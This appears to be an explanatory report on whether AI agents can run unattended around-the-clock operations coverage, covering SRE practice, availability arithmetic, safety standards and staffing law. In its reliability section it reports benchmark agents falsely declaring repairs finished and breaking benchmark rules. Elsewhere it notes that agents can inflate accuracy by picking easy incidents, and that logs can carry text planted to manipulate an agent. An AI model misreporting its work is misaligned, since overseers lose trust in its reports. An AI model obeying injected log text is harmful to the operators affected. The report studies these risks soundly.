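# Can autonomous AI agents provide continuous, unattended operations coverage?

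## What operations coverage is and what "unattended" means

Operations coverage means having someone or something ready at all hours to detect, diagnose and resolve failures in a running system. Power grids, railways, hospitals, emergency call centres and the computing services behind them all need it, because they run through the night and can fail at any time. People provide most of this coverage by working shifts or being on call. Engineers have recently begun to try AI agents for the work. These are language models that pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing a tool, using it and reading the result. Unattended coverage would mean that an agent does the job around the clock, with no person watching and nobody to call when it gets stuck. Whether an agent could do that is a much narrower question than whether agents are useful in operations, though people often confuse the two.

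Most of the evidence on agents, and most of the vocabulary, comes from cloud and IT operations. Many of the terms come from site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google founded over two decades ago to keep its services running.

### One incident, from failure to review

At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, computers in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could no longer find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a numerical address. One program drew up plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries, and several copies of another program applied them. One copy ran unusually late and wrote an old plan over a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date. This left DynamoDB's regional name with no numerical address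 and every copy unable to apply a new plan, so people had to make the repair.

An incident is a period in which a service breaks, or is about to break, its performance objective. Detection comes first. AWS gives no time for its first alert and writes only that it engaged its engineering teams immediately. In Google's *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise alerting on what users experience, because a system's internal readings are a poor guide to harm. The next step is triage, which means grouping related alerts, judging how serious the problem is and finding the team responsible. In the AWS outage, errors had appeared within eight minutes in the sign-in page, the call-centre product and Lambda, a service for running small programs, all from the same empty DNS record.

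Diagnosis identifies the component and the change or condition that caused the incident. By 12:38 the engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS state. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause. By 1:15 temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools that the engineers needed to continue. By 2:25 the engineers had restored the DNS records. The timing flaw in the two programs remained, so AWS switched both off worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

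Confirming that the outage was over required checking more than DynamoDB, which was back by 2:40 a.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had meanwhile lost contact with many of them, and it collapsed under the load of reconnecting. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and its engineers tried several things before they throttled incoming work and began restarting machines at 4:14 a.m. Related failures continued until 2:20 p.m., so anyone who had checked only the database would have closed the incident nearly twelve hours early. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated IT operations, uses a stricter test. It counts recovery as complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues downstream have drained to an acceptable level.

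The last step is review, usually in a written postmortem that avoids blaming individuals. AWS's list of changes included a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover and new tests of the server-management system's recovery.

These stages carry over fairly easily to other sectors. Crume and colleagues explain that Google's command structure adapts the Incident Command System, a US standard for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The repairs carry over less well because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, restarting an instance depends on the instance being replaceable, which is true of most cloud servers but not of a substation transformer.

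### Availability and time

Availability is the share of time in which a system does what its users need. A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for a service, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly in a month. The error budget is the shortfall that the target permits. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, suggests that teams use it for more frequent releases or stress tests on the live system.

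Small changes in the availability target make large differences to the response required. Google's *Being On-Call* calculates that 99.99% availability over a quarter allows about 13 minutes of downtime. If all of DynamoDB's 172 minutes counted as downtime, they would use up thirteen quarters' allowance.

Time to detect runs from the start of a failure to its detection. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures it from when customers first feel the impact, even if monitoring missed it. Time to mitigate runs from the start of the failure to the restoration of service. Reports on agents often quote average time to mitigate, but Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulation and statistical analysis to show that this average is a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends.

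The error budget also depends on someone being allowed to trade reliability for other goals. At Google, engineers agree on the acceptable risk with the product's owners. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that in safety-critical systems, the definition of the product or service typically sets the acceptable risk in advance.

### On-call work

A person on call carries a device that alerts, or "pages", them and must start work within an agreed time. At Google, this is typically five minutes for user-facing services and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. Many teams have a primary, who takes the page, and a secondary, who in some teams picks up whatever the primary misses. Google wants its engineers on call for at most a quarter of their time, so a single site with two people always on call needs at least eight engineers. For a team split between two sites, Google recommends at least six engineers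 at each, so that each site can cover its own daytime and nobody works nights, which is called "follow the sun". An incident takes about six hours of work, including analysis and follow-up, so a twelve-hour shift has room for at most two.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works on such a rota, with London handing over to the US West Coast at 6 p.m. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk posted in August 2026, Palcuie says engineers elsewhere have it harder, with perhaps four people on a rota, a page at 3 a.m., another at 4:30 and a meeting at nine. During an incident, the outgoing engineer also has to pass on what they know. Google's *Managing Incidents* calls for a clear, live handoff and a shared document that responders keep up to date throughout. Palcuie has Claude summarise the on-call channel for the next shift and says this is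 probably the simplest gain available.

When the person on call cannot solve a problem, they escalate it, often to the developers of the failing system, who at Google usually keep their own 24-hour rota. When an agent takes the alert first, escalation means handing the incident to a person. O'Reilly's *On-Call* explains that escalations need a human point of contact because most of Google's SRE teams have not fully automated their operational tasks.

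People are an imperfect standard of comparison. Taylor describes an engineer who acknowledges a page in the middle of the night and goes back to bed while the incident grows. Taylor advises looking at the training, the wording of the alert and the number of alerts the engineer was getting.

### What an agent adds to scripts

Automation was part of operations long before language models. When a clear signal identifies a particular failure, a script can apply the remedy, sometimes before anyone knows the cause, as Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recommend in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. But a script handles only the situations its author foresaw, and the DynamoDB programs had no way to recover from the state they had created.

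An agent chooses its path as it goes. It might query request records after noticing slow responses, then inspect a recent software release because several services still look suspect, then stop and escalate because the evidence will not settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues write each such decision as

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

where B is the agent's current view of the candidate causes, O everything it has observed so far, G the map of which components depend on which, K its stored operational knowledge, T its tools and P its permissions. The policy π picks the decision d, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. One constraint applies: any action must belong to the set that the agent may take without a new human decision. For unattended work this constraint is the crux. If the remedy lies outside the set and nobody is there to widen it, a correct diagnosis restores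 nothing.

The three kinds of tools differ mainly in what they can damage. Read tools fetch metrics (measurements over time), logs (text records that programs write), traces (one request's route through many services) and deployment records (what changed, and when). Test tools run health checks or replay traffic. Write tools change the live system by restarting a process, rolling back a release, adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere.

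Palcuie's best example needed only read tools. On New Year's Eve, with few staff working, errors began to climb on one of Anthropic's models, and he asked Claude to look. Claude found a fault in the image-processing code, then noticed that the failing requests each carried exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. About 4,000 accounts matched the same sign-up pattern, and most of them were dormant. Claude concluded that it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug with another team and not investigated further.

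In Palcuie's counterexample, Anthropic's servers lose a cache of partly finished computation and have to redo the work, so requests and errors rise together. Claude attributed that graph to a surge in demand every time, even though Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. If Claude is only advising, this mistake wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time or misleads a newcomer. An agent with write tools could have added servers while the real fault continued. This is one engineer's account of his own employer's product, and newer models may do better, but the same agent was excellent at gathering evidence and unreliable at identifying causes, which is a good reason to judge the two abilities separately.

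A bad change can also do more harm than the failure it was meant to fix. Walcer and colleagues describe a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, during which a risky procedure for shedding load fixed nothing and set off a cascade of further failures. The risk also depends on when a command is run. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues give an example in *AI in SRE*, Google's white paper on its agents. Draining a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the traffic rotation, is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk at a regional peak. Reading data is safer than making changes, but it still carries risk because logs can contain text that an outsider wrote to manipulate the agent. Zhao and colleagues want agents to treat all such data as untrusted.

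### Three different claims

"AI handles our incidents" can mean that the agent investigates and a person acts, that the agent acts and a person can be called, or that the agent acts and nobody can be called. Coverage is unattended when nobody is watching and the agent can act without prior approval. Human fallback is a person who can be called to take over when the agent cannot resolve an incident. Only the third arrangement provides unattended coverage without human fallback.

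Palcuie uses Claude to investigate incidents, and he answers "no" to the question of whether it could replace the rota. Moving to an agent that acts while a person sleeps near a phone is a large technical step, but it changes staffing less than one might expect. Google's minimum of eight engineers comes from keeping two people on call at all hours and capping on-call time at a quarter of each person's time, regardless of the number of incidents. An agent that resolved nine incidents in ten would let those eight people sleep better, but the organisation would still need all eight unless it accepted a slower human response or gave up the secondary. It would get the full saving only by removing the human fallback, which would also expose it to the full risk.

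### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade systems by how much of the work software does. Their table counts monitoring as automatic even at L0, although their text describes L0 as entirely human. The examples at L0 and L4 are illustrations, and the rest are Google's own systems.

| Level | What software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | At most, monitoring | An engineer reads the dashboards after an alert and types the rollback command |
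| L1, assisted | Monitors and investigates | Incident Hypothesis offers the engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it |
| L2, partial | Also carries out a change once a person approves it | AI Operator, Google's incident agent, on critical operations |
| L3, high | Also approves its own changes in specific, well-defined situations | AI Operator on minor incidents |
| L4, full | Manages the whole incident, trying other remedies if the first fails | An agent rolls back a release, sees errors persist, moves traffic away and watches until the service is stable |

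The scale does not record whether anyone is on call, so L4 does not necessarily mean unattended coverage without fallback. Google's agents rely on people even at L3. AI Operator escalates immediately when it cannot find the cause or when the situation falls outside its safe limits. A separate control system checks each proposed change, and if the risk looks high, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer for approval. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress. With no engineer to respond, the downgraded request would wait indefinitely, and this safeguard against bad changes could prolong an outage.

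Zhao and colleagues use a separate scale, also numbered L0 to L4. Their L4 means carrying out pre-approved, reversible actions, which is closer to Google's L3, so a claim of "L4" needs to include the scale.

### Evidence grades

How much authority an agent has is separate from how well it has been tested. Zhao and colleagues use five grades for the testing.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
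|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Concept only | That a design is feasible | That it works |
| E1 | Benchmark, including deliberately injected faults | How systems compare in accuracy | How they behave when faults arise naturally |
| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Performance on a realistic mix of cases | Performance without hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or user study | That people use the system | That outcomes improved |
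| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | Effects on recovery, and harmful side effects | Effects under conditions outside the trial |

An evidence grade applies to the component tested. If a company runs an agent's data collector in production but tests the agent's diagnoses on old incidents, the evidence for the diagnoses is graded E2.

Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and audited 22 systems that use language models. Twenty of them only advise or investigate. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, change systems by themselves. Nissist's developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers on five incidents (E3), and STRATUS has results from interactive benchmarks (E1). Nissist passes any action that its tools do not support to an engineer, so it has human fallback. The only E4 result in the literature they reviewed is for Narya, an older system that does not use a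 language model. Narya predicts failures and protects virtual machines by taking preventive actions from a short list.

If engineers were on call during an E4 trial, even that trial would not settle whether the agent could work without human backup. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or by transferring unresolved work to people, and they ask for both the number of eligible incidents and the number attempted. A handover may be the right decision when engineers are on call, but it leaves the service down when nobody is, so a success rate that omits escalations cannot support a claim about coverage without human backup.

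## Availability, response-time and staffing requirements in critical systems

A service needs night cover unless it can stay broken until morning, so its availability target largely determines how quickly a person or an automated system must respond. The table below assumes no planned downtime, as Google's *Availability Table* does, and counts a year as 365 days and a month as 30. The last column shows how many five-minute waits for an on-call engineer would use up the year's allowed downtime, leaving no time for repairs.

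| Availability | Downtime a year | Downtime a month | Five-minute waits that fill the year's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,256 minutes (3.65 days) | 7.2 hours | 1,051 |
| 99.9% | 526 minutes (8.76 hours) | 43 minutes | 105 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 10 |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds | 1 |

A service with a 99% yearly availability target can fail at 11 p.m. and wait for the day shift at 9 a.m. eight times a year. If the 99% target is monthly, it allows only 7.2 hours of downtime, so a single ten-hour wait would break it. A 99.9% target does not allow even one such wait a year, so someone has to be reachable overnight, but that person does not have to respond immediately. A thirty-minute response, which Google accepts for its less urgent services, would leave more than eight hours of the yearly allowance.

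### Why strict targets leave no time to wake anyone

At 99.99%, the 53 minutes have to cover several outages, some of which start in other services. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, work through an example. Their service depends on five others, and a failure in any of them takes it down. Each of the five meets a 99.999% target, so together they may cost the service 26 minutes a year, which leaves 27 for its own faults. The service runs as five separate parts. In a year it expects one complete outage and three outages that each affect a single part, which adds up to

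1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6 complete outages.

Dividing 27 minutes by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes for each incident. Treynor and colleagues allow two minutes for monitoring, five for the on-call engineer to start investigating, and ten for mitigation.

The engineer's five minutes are nearly a third of the total, and the service stays broken during that time. An agent that started as soon as the alert fired would have fifteen minutes for mitigation instead of ten. This helps only if the agent completes the mitigation. If it works for fifteen minutes and then escalates, the engineer is paged just as the time runs out. An organisation that wants human fallback to help meet a 99.99% target would therefore have to page the engineer when the agent starts, or soon after, and the engineer would lose much of the sleep that the agent was supposed to protect.

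At 99.999% availability, the same arithmetic leaves no time for any responder to act. If every allowance in the example shrinks tenfold and outages stay as frequent, each complete outage can last only about 100 seconds, less than the two minutes the example allots to monitoring alone. An agent that needs several minutes to read logs and compare explanations would miss this target almost as surely as an engineer who is asleep when the outage starts.

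Treynor and colleagues recommend automatic failover, which routes requests to a working copy of the failed component, because the service has probably used up its error budget by the time a person comes online to trigger it. They also suggest automatically rolling back bad releases once a team trusts its monitoring. Neither measure needs a language model. An agent's speed therefore seems most valuable between roughly 99.9% and 99.99% availability, where a failure cannot wait until morning but there is still time to investigate. Above that range, mechanisms that engineers build beforehand have to handle most of the repair.

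The time available to respond to an outage depends partly on how the service is designed. Treynor and colleagues list three ways to make a service more available: fewer outages, smaller outages and faster recovery. In their example, an outage confined to one of a service's five parts could last 85 minutes and reduce availability no more than a 17-minute outage of the whole service. An operator who doubts that an agent can work quickly could split the service into more isolated parts to give the agent more time. Partial outages also show the limits of counting minutes. Google notes that time-based measures of availability are usually not meaningful for its own services, which run worldwide and are seldom entirely up or down.

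Availability targets are often negotiable. Treynor and colleagues argue that most software should not aim for 100%, because users reach it through laptops, home networks and internet providers that fail more often than the service does. They exempt antilock brakes and pacemakers. Google aims for 99.99% internally on some services but promises customers less. Treynor and colleagues also think that a team that cannot deliver the availability others rely on should often publish a lower figure. A cloud company that wants to try unattended coverage can lower its target and accept losing some customers, but a grid operator or an ambulance service has much less freedom to do so.

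### Targets for the system, its monitoring, its responders and its safety functions

Of the three targets in the example, the 53 minutes apply to the system as users experience it, the two minutes to monitoring and the five minutes to the responder. A team can meet one and miss the others. For example, Taylor's engineer, who acknowledged a page and went back to bed, may well have met the response target.

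The response target is almost meaningless for an agent, because an agent can acknowledge every alert within a second, at any hour, whether or not it can do anything about the problem. Its response time is therefore weak evidence of coverage, and time to mitigate is a better measure. The monitoring target still matters, because an agent that waits for alerts can't start until monitoring detects the failure, and won't start at all if monitoring misses it.

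Safety engineers set a fourth kind of target, the safety integrity level (SIL) of a safety function. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these functions into four SILs. For functions that rarely have to act, the level depends on the average probability that they fail when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the bands in the second and third columns below. The last column applies to functions that act often or continuously.

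| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous once in ten years, a valve function with a failure probability of 0.005 (SIL 2) would let the pressure through about once in 2,000 years. This protection has little to do with availability. Overly sensitive safety functions can stop production every week, which gives a plant poor availability but excellent protection. A plant can also run for years without a stop while a valve it will need in an emergency is stuck.

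Hidden faults like that stuck valve dominate the calculation. For a single device whose faults nobody notices until the next test, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between tests. The half is there because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. With one such fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044, or SIL 2. With a monthly test it falls to about 0.0004, or SIL 3. The 61508 Association lists proof tests and automatic diagnostics as the two things for which this measure gives credit.

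It is hard to see how an AI agent could earn a SIL in this way. The formula covers random hardware failures and assumes that a test reveals whether the device works. A test can show that a valve closes, but it shows much less about a language model, which may diagnose one incident correctly and misread the next one that looks slightly different. For design errors, IEC 61508 relies mainly on requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the system. An agent with a 99.9% success rate on past incidents would numerically match the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but it would not have met the standard for either.

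The probabilities in the second column apply only to functions that act no more than about once a year. The service in Treynor and colleagues' example has four outages of its own a year, so an agent responsible for it would fall under the hourly rates. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or over eleven years.

### What the rules require in each sector

Some rules require a particular result, some set a deadline, and some require a person in a particular post. An agent can meet the first two kinds if it performs well enough, but it cannot fill a post that requires a person, however well it performs.

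Requirements for cloud services mostly specify results. A customer whose contract promises 99.9% availability has no say in whether a person, a script or an agent restores the service. Google's on-call teams do have response deadlines, but these are private agreements. Google describes them as a matter for the on-call team and the system's owners, who could agree to let an agent respond to the first page.

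Emergency call centres have much shorter deadlines. Under a 2020 standard from NENA, the US association for emergency numbers, they should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. Software can pick up faster than that, but someone still has to work out what is happening and send help. Like the deadlines for on-call engineers, this one was designed for people and is a poor test of software.

NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, a firm must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An agent could draft and send these reports, but a firm with nobody on duty would first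 have to settle whether it becomes aware of an incident when the agent detects it or when an employee reads about it the next morning.

Version 4 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, goes further and requires designated personnel to be available around the clock to respond to suspected security incidents. The standard is contractual, so the card industry could revise it without legislation. Unless it does, a retailer that takes card payments could let an agent do most of the investigating but would still need people on call at all hours.

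The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. Its standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires three kinds of organisation to fill their real-time control posts with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate: reliability coordinators, which oversee a wide area; transmission operators, which run the lines; and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. For reliability coordinators, the required competence ranges from balancing supply and demand to emergency operations.

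Under the version of the NERC standard that US regulators approved in November 2018, uncertified staff may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same post, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Organisations must keep work schedules or logs that show who was on duty. NERC grades violations of its standards by severity, and it classes any failure to put a certified operator in a post as severe. The standard does not limit the software that the operator uses, so an agent could do a large share of the work without any change to the rule. A certified person would still have to be at the desk, so the grid company would save nothing on night shifts.

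### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plants have the most detailed staffing law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed control room staffing after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In July 1983, it published a rule that set a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times to deal with normal and emergency conditions.

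The NRC's 1995 *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a case that shows how strictly minimum staffing rules apply. Both reactor operators on shift left the control room while the plant was running. A senior operator stayed with three unlicensed trainees, who were sitting at the controls and at the senior operator's desk. One trainee realised that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged a colleague to come back. Although four people had been watching the plant, the control room was below the legal minimum because the trainees were unlicensed. An AI agent, however capable, would not have counted toward that minimum either.

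Part 53, a newer and less restrictive set of NRC rules, is open to every type of reactor and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to *Part 57*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank. The rules separate plants that need their operators to act in an accident from "self-reliant" plants that do not. Applicants must explain how they divide each safety function between people, automation and the physical properties of the plant, so the NRC is clearly prepared to rely on automation and physics for protection.

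Even so, a self-reliant plant cannot run without people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. They must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are, which suggests that they need not be in a traditional control room. In all plant conditions, they must also have access to someone with an engineering degree or a professional engineer's licence, in case they face a situation their procedures and training do not cover.

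The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve the controls, as long as they follow the licence's conditions. But the licence goes to an "individual employed" in such a job, which is difficult to read as including software.

An exception for load following, which means raising or lowering a reactor's output to match demand on the grid, comes closer to unattended operation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* permits load following if any one of an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately reject a demand that would endanger the plant. A licensed operator usually has to monitor the plant while other equipment changes its power level. That duty does not apply during load following, but the general duty to monitor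 the reactors does.

The same regulations let a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would do, but a licensed operator must approve the departure first. Software may therefore handle a narrow, well-understood task, but a person must decide how to handle unforeseen problems, which are the kind people usually propose AI agents for.

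The table compares these requirements. "By performance" means that an agent could comply by doing the job well enough, without a change to the rule.

| Rule or agreement | Requirement | What it sets | Could an agent comply by performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service objective of 99.99%, as in Treynor and colleagues | At most 53 minutes of downtime a year | Result | Yes |
| On-call agreements at Google | Start work within 5 or 30 minutes | Response time | Yes |
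| NENA standard for 911 calls | Answer 90% within 15 seconds | Response time | On speed, yes |
| NIS2 and DORA | First report within 24 hours at most | Reporting deadline | Probably, though the firm stays responsible |
| PCI DSS | Designated staff available at all hours | Person | No |
| Grid control posts under NERC | A certified operator in each post | Qualified person | No |
| Control rooms under the NRC's older rules | A senior operator present whenever the reactor runs | Qualified person | No |
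| Self-reliant reactors under the Code of Federal Regulations | Licensed operators who monitor continually | Qualified person | No |

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves, whereas the rules above regulate the people who run a system. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including by interrupting them. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. These duties had not yet taken effect as of October 2026.

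Much depends on whether an agent counts as a "safety component". An agent that decides when to disconnect part of a network to prevent damage probably does, while one that restarts a slow web server probably does not, even at an electricity company. Article 14 ties the degree of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so it does not clearly require a person to watch constantly or approve every action. An on-call engineer with a stop button might be enough in some cases. Having nobody on call is much harder to reconcile with Article 14, so for safety components the Act appears to rule out unattended coverage without human fallback.

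### Posts that people have already left

Some critical posts have been unstaffed for decades, but regulators have usually accepted this only where the equipment can fall back to a safe state. The safe state depends on the equipment's purpose. Treynor and colleagues give the example of a door that normally needs a badge. In a power failure, a building's exit should unlock so that people can leave, while a bank vault should stay locked.

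Many merchant ships leave their engine rooms unattended for part of the day, with one engineer on duty and the engineers a few decks away. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, permits this if the ship is as safe, in all sailing conditions, as one with engineers in the engine room. Alarms must reach the engineers' cabins and shared rooms, and if nobody responds within a limited time, a further alarm calls the engineers. A separate safety system stops machinery automatically when a serious fault creates immediate danger. Because a ship without propulsion may drift onto rocks, SOLAS allows an automatic shutdown of propulsion only where carrying on could lead to serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion.

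Driverless metros have a simpler safe state, since a train can nearly always stop. Their designers have to show that the system handles the hazards a driver would otherwise watch for, such as a person on the track or a passenger caught in a door. Platform screen doors and obstacle detectors address many of these hazards. Stopping a train protects it from collision but can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel, perhaps with smoke, so the operator keeps staff in a control centre and others who can travel to the train. Removing drivers cut the number of people needed, but people are still the fallback.

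The most ambitious proposal is Part 57, a further set of rules that the NRC put forward in spring 2026 for microreactors (very small nuclear reactors) and other designs with similarly low risks. According to the NRC, applicants could include design features and operating programmes that allow off-site or autonomous operation. The draft in the Federal Register (2026) separates remote monitoring (observing data from outside the site) from remote operation (controlling the reactor from outside the site), so a company could have permission to monitor a reactor remotely without having permission to operate it that way.

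To qualify, a reactor would have to stay within a limit on the amount of fuel and pass an accident test. The applicant assumes that a safety component fails, the barriers around the fuel are damaged and the weather is unfavourable, then calculates the dose for a member of the public who stands at the most exposed spot outside the restricted area and takes no protective action. That dose must not exceed 10 millisieverts. "Safe shutdown" in the draft means stable conditions during an accident after the plant has lost both its outside electricity supply and its emergency power.

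The applicant therefore has to show that the reactor's design is suitable, and the skill of the person or system controlling it counts for little. The NRC describes suitable designs as able to prevent or mitigate accidents without active systems or operator intervention. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that an NRC official compared the risk of these designs to that of research and test reactors. If an AI agent at such a plant failed, the likely result would be lost electricity rather than a release of radiation.

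Part 57 was still a proposal when the Breakthrough Institute analysed it, and the institute warned that the rule's assumptions about remote and autonomous operation could create new boundary problems. Still, nuclear law is changing quickly, although its staffing rules are old. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes another proposal, from July 2026, that contains 17 reforms and runs to 553 pages. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version ready for review around the end of the year. Legal duties to have a person on shift may not last as long as they have in the past, at least for plants that can operate safely without one.

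Few of the services that AI agents now help to run have a safe state of this kind. Operators can stop a reactor to protect the public, but if they stop a database, they cause an outage. Treynor and colleagues describe a partial substitute, in which a service that has lost one of its dependencies keeps answering from stored data and refuses requests once the data is too old to use. How much this helps depends on how quickly the data becomes outdated. A shop could probably show yesterday's product descriptions all night, but yesterday's stock levels might cause trouble within minutes. An ambulance dispatcher cannot work from old locations at all. If a service's stored data would stay usable until morning, an agent that fails overnight does limited harm even if nobody is on call, so an operator who wants to try unattended coverage could reasonably start with such services.

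## Calculations of how reliable an unattended agent must be

How much an agent improves availability depends on how often it succeeds and on what happens when it fails. One formula covers both. If a service has N incidents a year, its yearly downtime D is

D = N[p·a + (1 − p)(r·h + (1 − r)·n)]

The agent resolves a share p of the incidents, each in time a. It recognises a share r of its failures and escalates them, and the person it calls restores service in time h, counted from the start of the incident. The remaining failures are silent, which means that neither the agent nor any other monitor reports them. They last for time n, until somebody notices. (The repair would then take more time, which the formula ignores.)

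Suppose a service has 20 incidents a year, all at night, and the agent resolves 64.3% of them, the best pass rate that *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports on its benchmark of 20 repair tasks. Suppose also that the agent repairs a fault in 10 minutes, an on-call engineer takes 60 minutes, and an unnoticed failure lasts 480 minutes, until the day shift arrives.

| Arrangement | Downtime a year | Availability |
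|---|---|---|
| No night cover | 9,600 minutes | 98.17% |
| Agent alone | 3,556 minutes | 99.32% |
| Agent and engineer, half of failures escalated | 2,056 minutes | 99.61% |
| Engineer alone | 1,200 minutes | 99.77% |
| Agent and engineer, every failure escalated | 557 minutes | 99.89% |

The agent alone is six times as fast as the engineer but does far worse, because it fails about seven times a year and each failure lasts all night. These failures cause 96% of its downtime. An agent that failed just as often but repaired every other fault instantly would reach only 99.35% uptime.

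### The value of recognising failure

Giving the on-call engineer an agent can make the service less available. If the agent takes the first alert, the engineer sleeps until the agent escalates. When it escalates only half of its failures, availability drops from 99.77% to 99.61%. Each success saves 50 minutes compared with the engineer, but each silent failure costs an extra 420, which cancels more than eight successes. The gains and losses balance when

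p(h − a) = (1 − p)(1 − r)(n − h)

In the example, this happens at an r of about 0.79. Below that, the engineer would do better without the agent. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 would save as much downtime as raising p from 0.64 to 0.93.

A 99.9% availability target allows 526 minutes of downtime a year. With perfect escalation, the agent needs a p of about 0.67 to meet it, slightly more than the 0.64 in the example. With no escalation, it needs about 0.97, which means failing on 3% of incidents instead of 36%. If there is nobody to call, recognising a failure saves no time unless the agent can then put the service into a safe state or keep it answering from stored data until morning.

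Even a success rate of 0.97 meets the target only on average. At that rate, an agent has a 54% chance of resolving all 20 of a year's incidents. A single failure takes 480 minutes and the other 19 repairs take 190, so one failure is enough to miss the target, and the service would miss it in nearly half of all years. To meet the target in 95 years out of 100, the agent would have to resolve about 99.7% of incidents.

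Fu and colleagues did not measure r, because their agents could only declare a repair finished or carry on until they ran out of time. The agents' failures give a rough idea of r. In about a sixth of the failures, the agent never declared the repair finished, which an operator could treat as a call for help. In another 756 of the 1,948 failures, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its limits. Ordinary monitoring could catch these by using a timer to page the engineer if the service has not recovered. Together, these groups make up a little over half of the failures, well short of 79%. The comparison is loose, because in some of the other failures the agent broke the benchmark's rules without keeping the service down, and in others the fault would have set off a new alert when it returned.

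If a timer of this kind paged the engineer 15 minutes into every unresolved incident, and the repair then took the usual hour, availability would fall only from 99.89% to 99.87%. An agent could also reach an r of 1 by escalating everything, but the engineer would then get 20 calls a year instead of seven. The formula includes only downtime, so it doesn't account for the burden of those calls.

### What the formula leaves out

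The formula does not count any harm from a failed attempt. Suppose that once a year the agent's action turns a small fault into an outage that lasts ten hours longer than the fault would have. Those 600 minutes would cancel nearly all of the 643 minutes that an agent with perfect escalation saves compared with an engineer alone.

The calculation also treats incidents as separate, but faults often occur together. An engineer working alone has to handle simultaneous incidents one at a time, while a company can run several copies of an agent at once. This favours the agent, as long as the copies do not undo each other's repairs.

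Incidents also differ in difficulty. If the agent resolves the easy ones, those it escalates will probably take a person longer than average. If they take 90 minutes each instead of 60, the best arrangement in the table falls to 99.85%.

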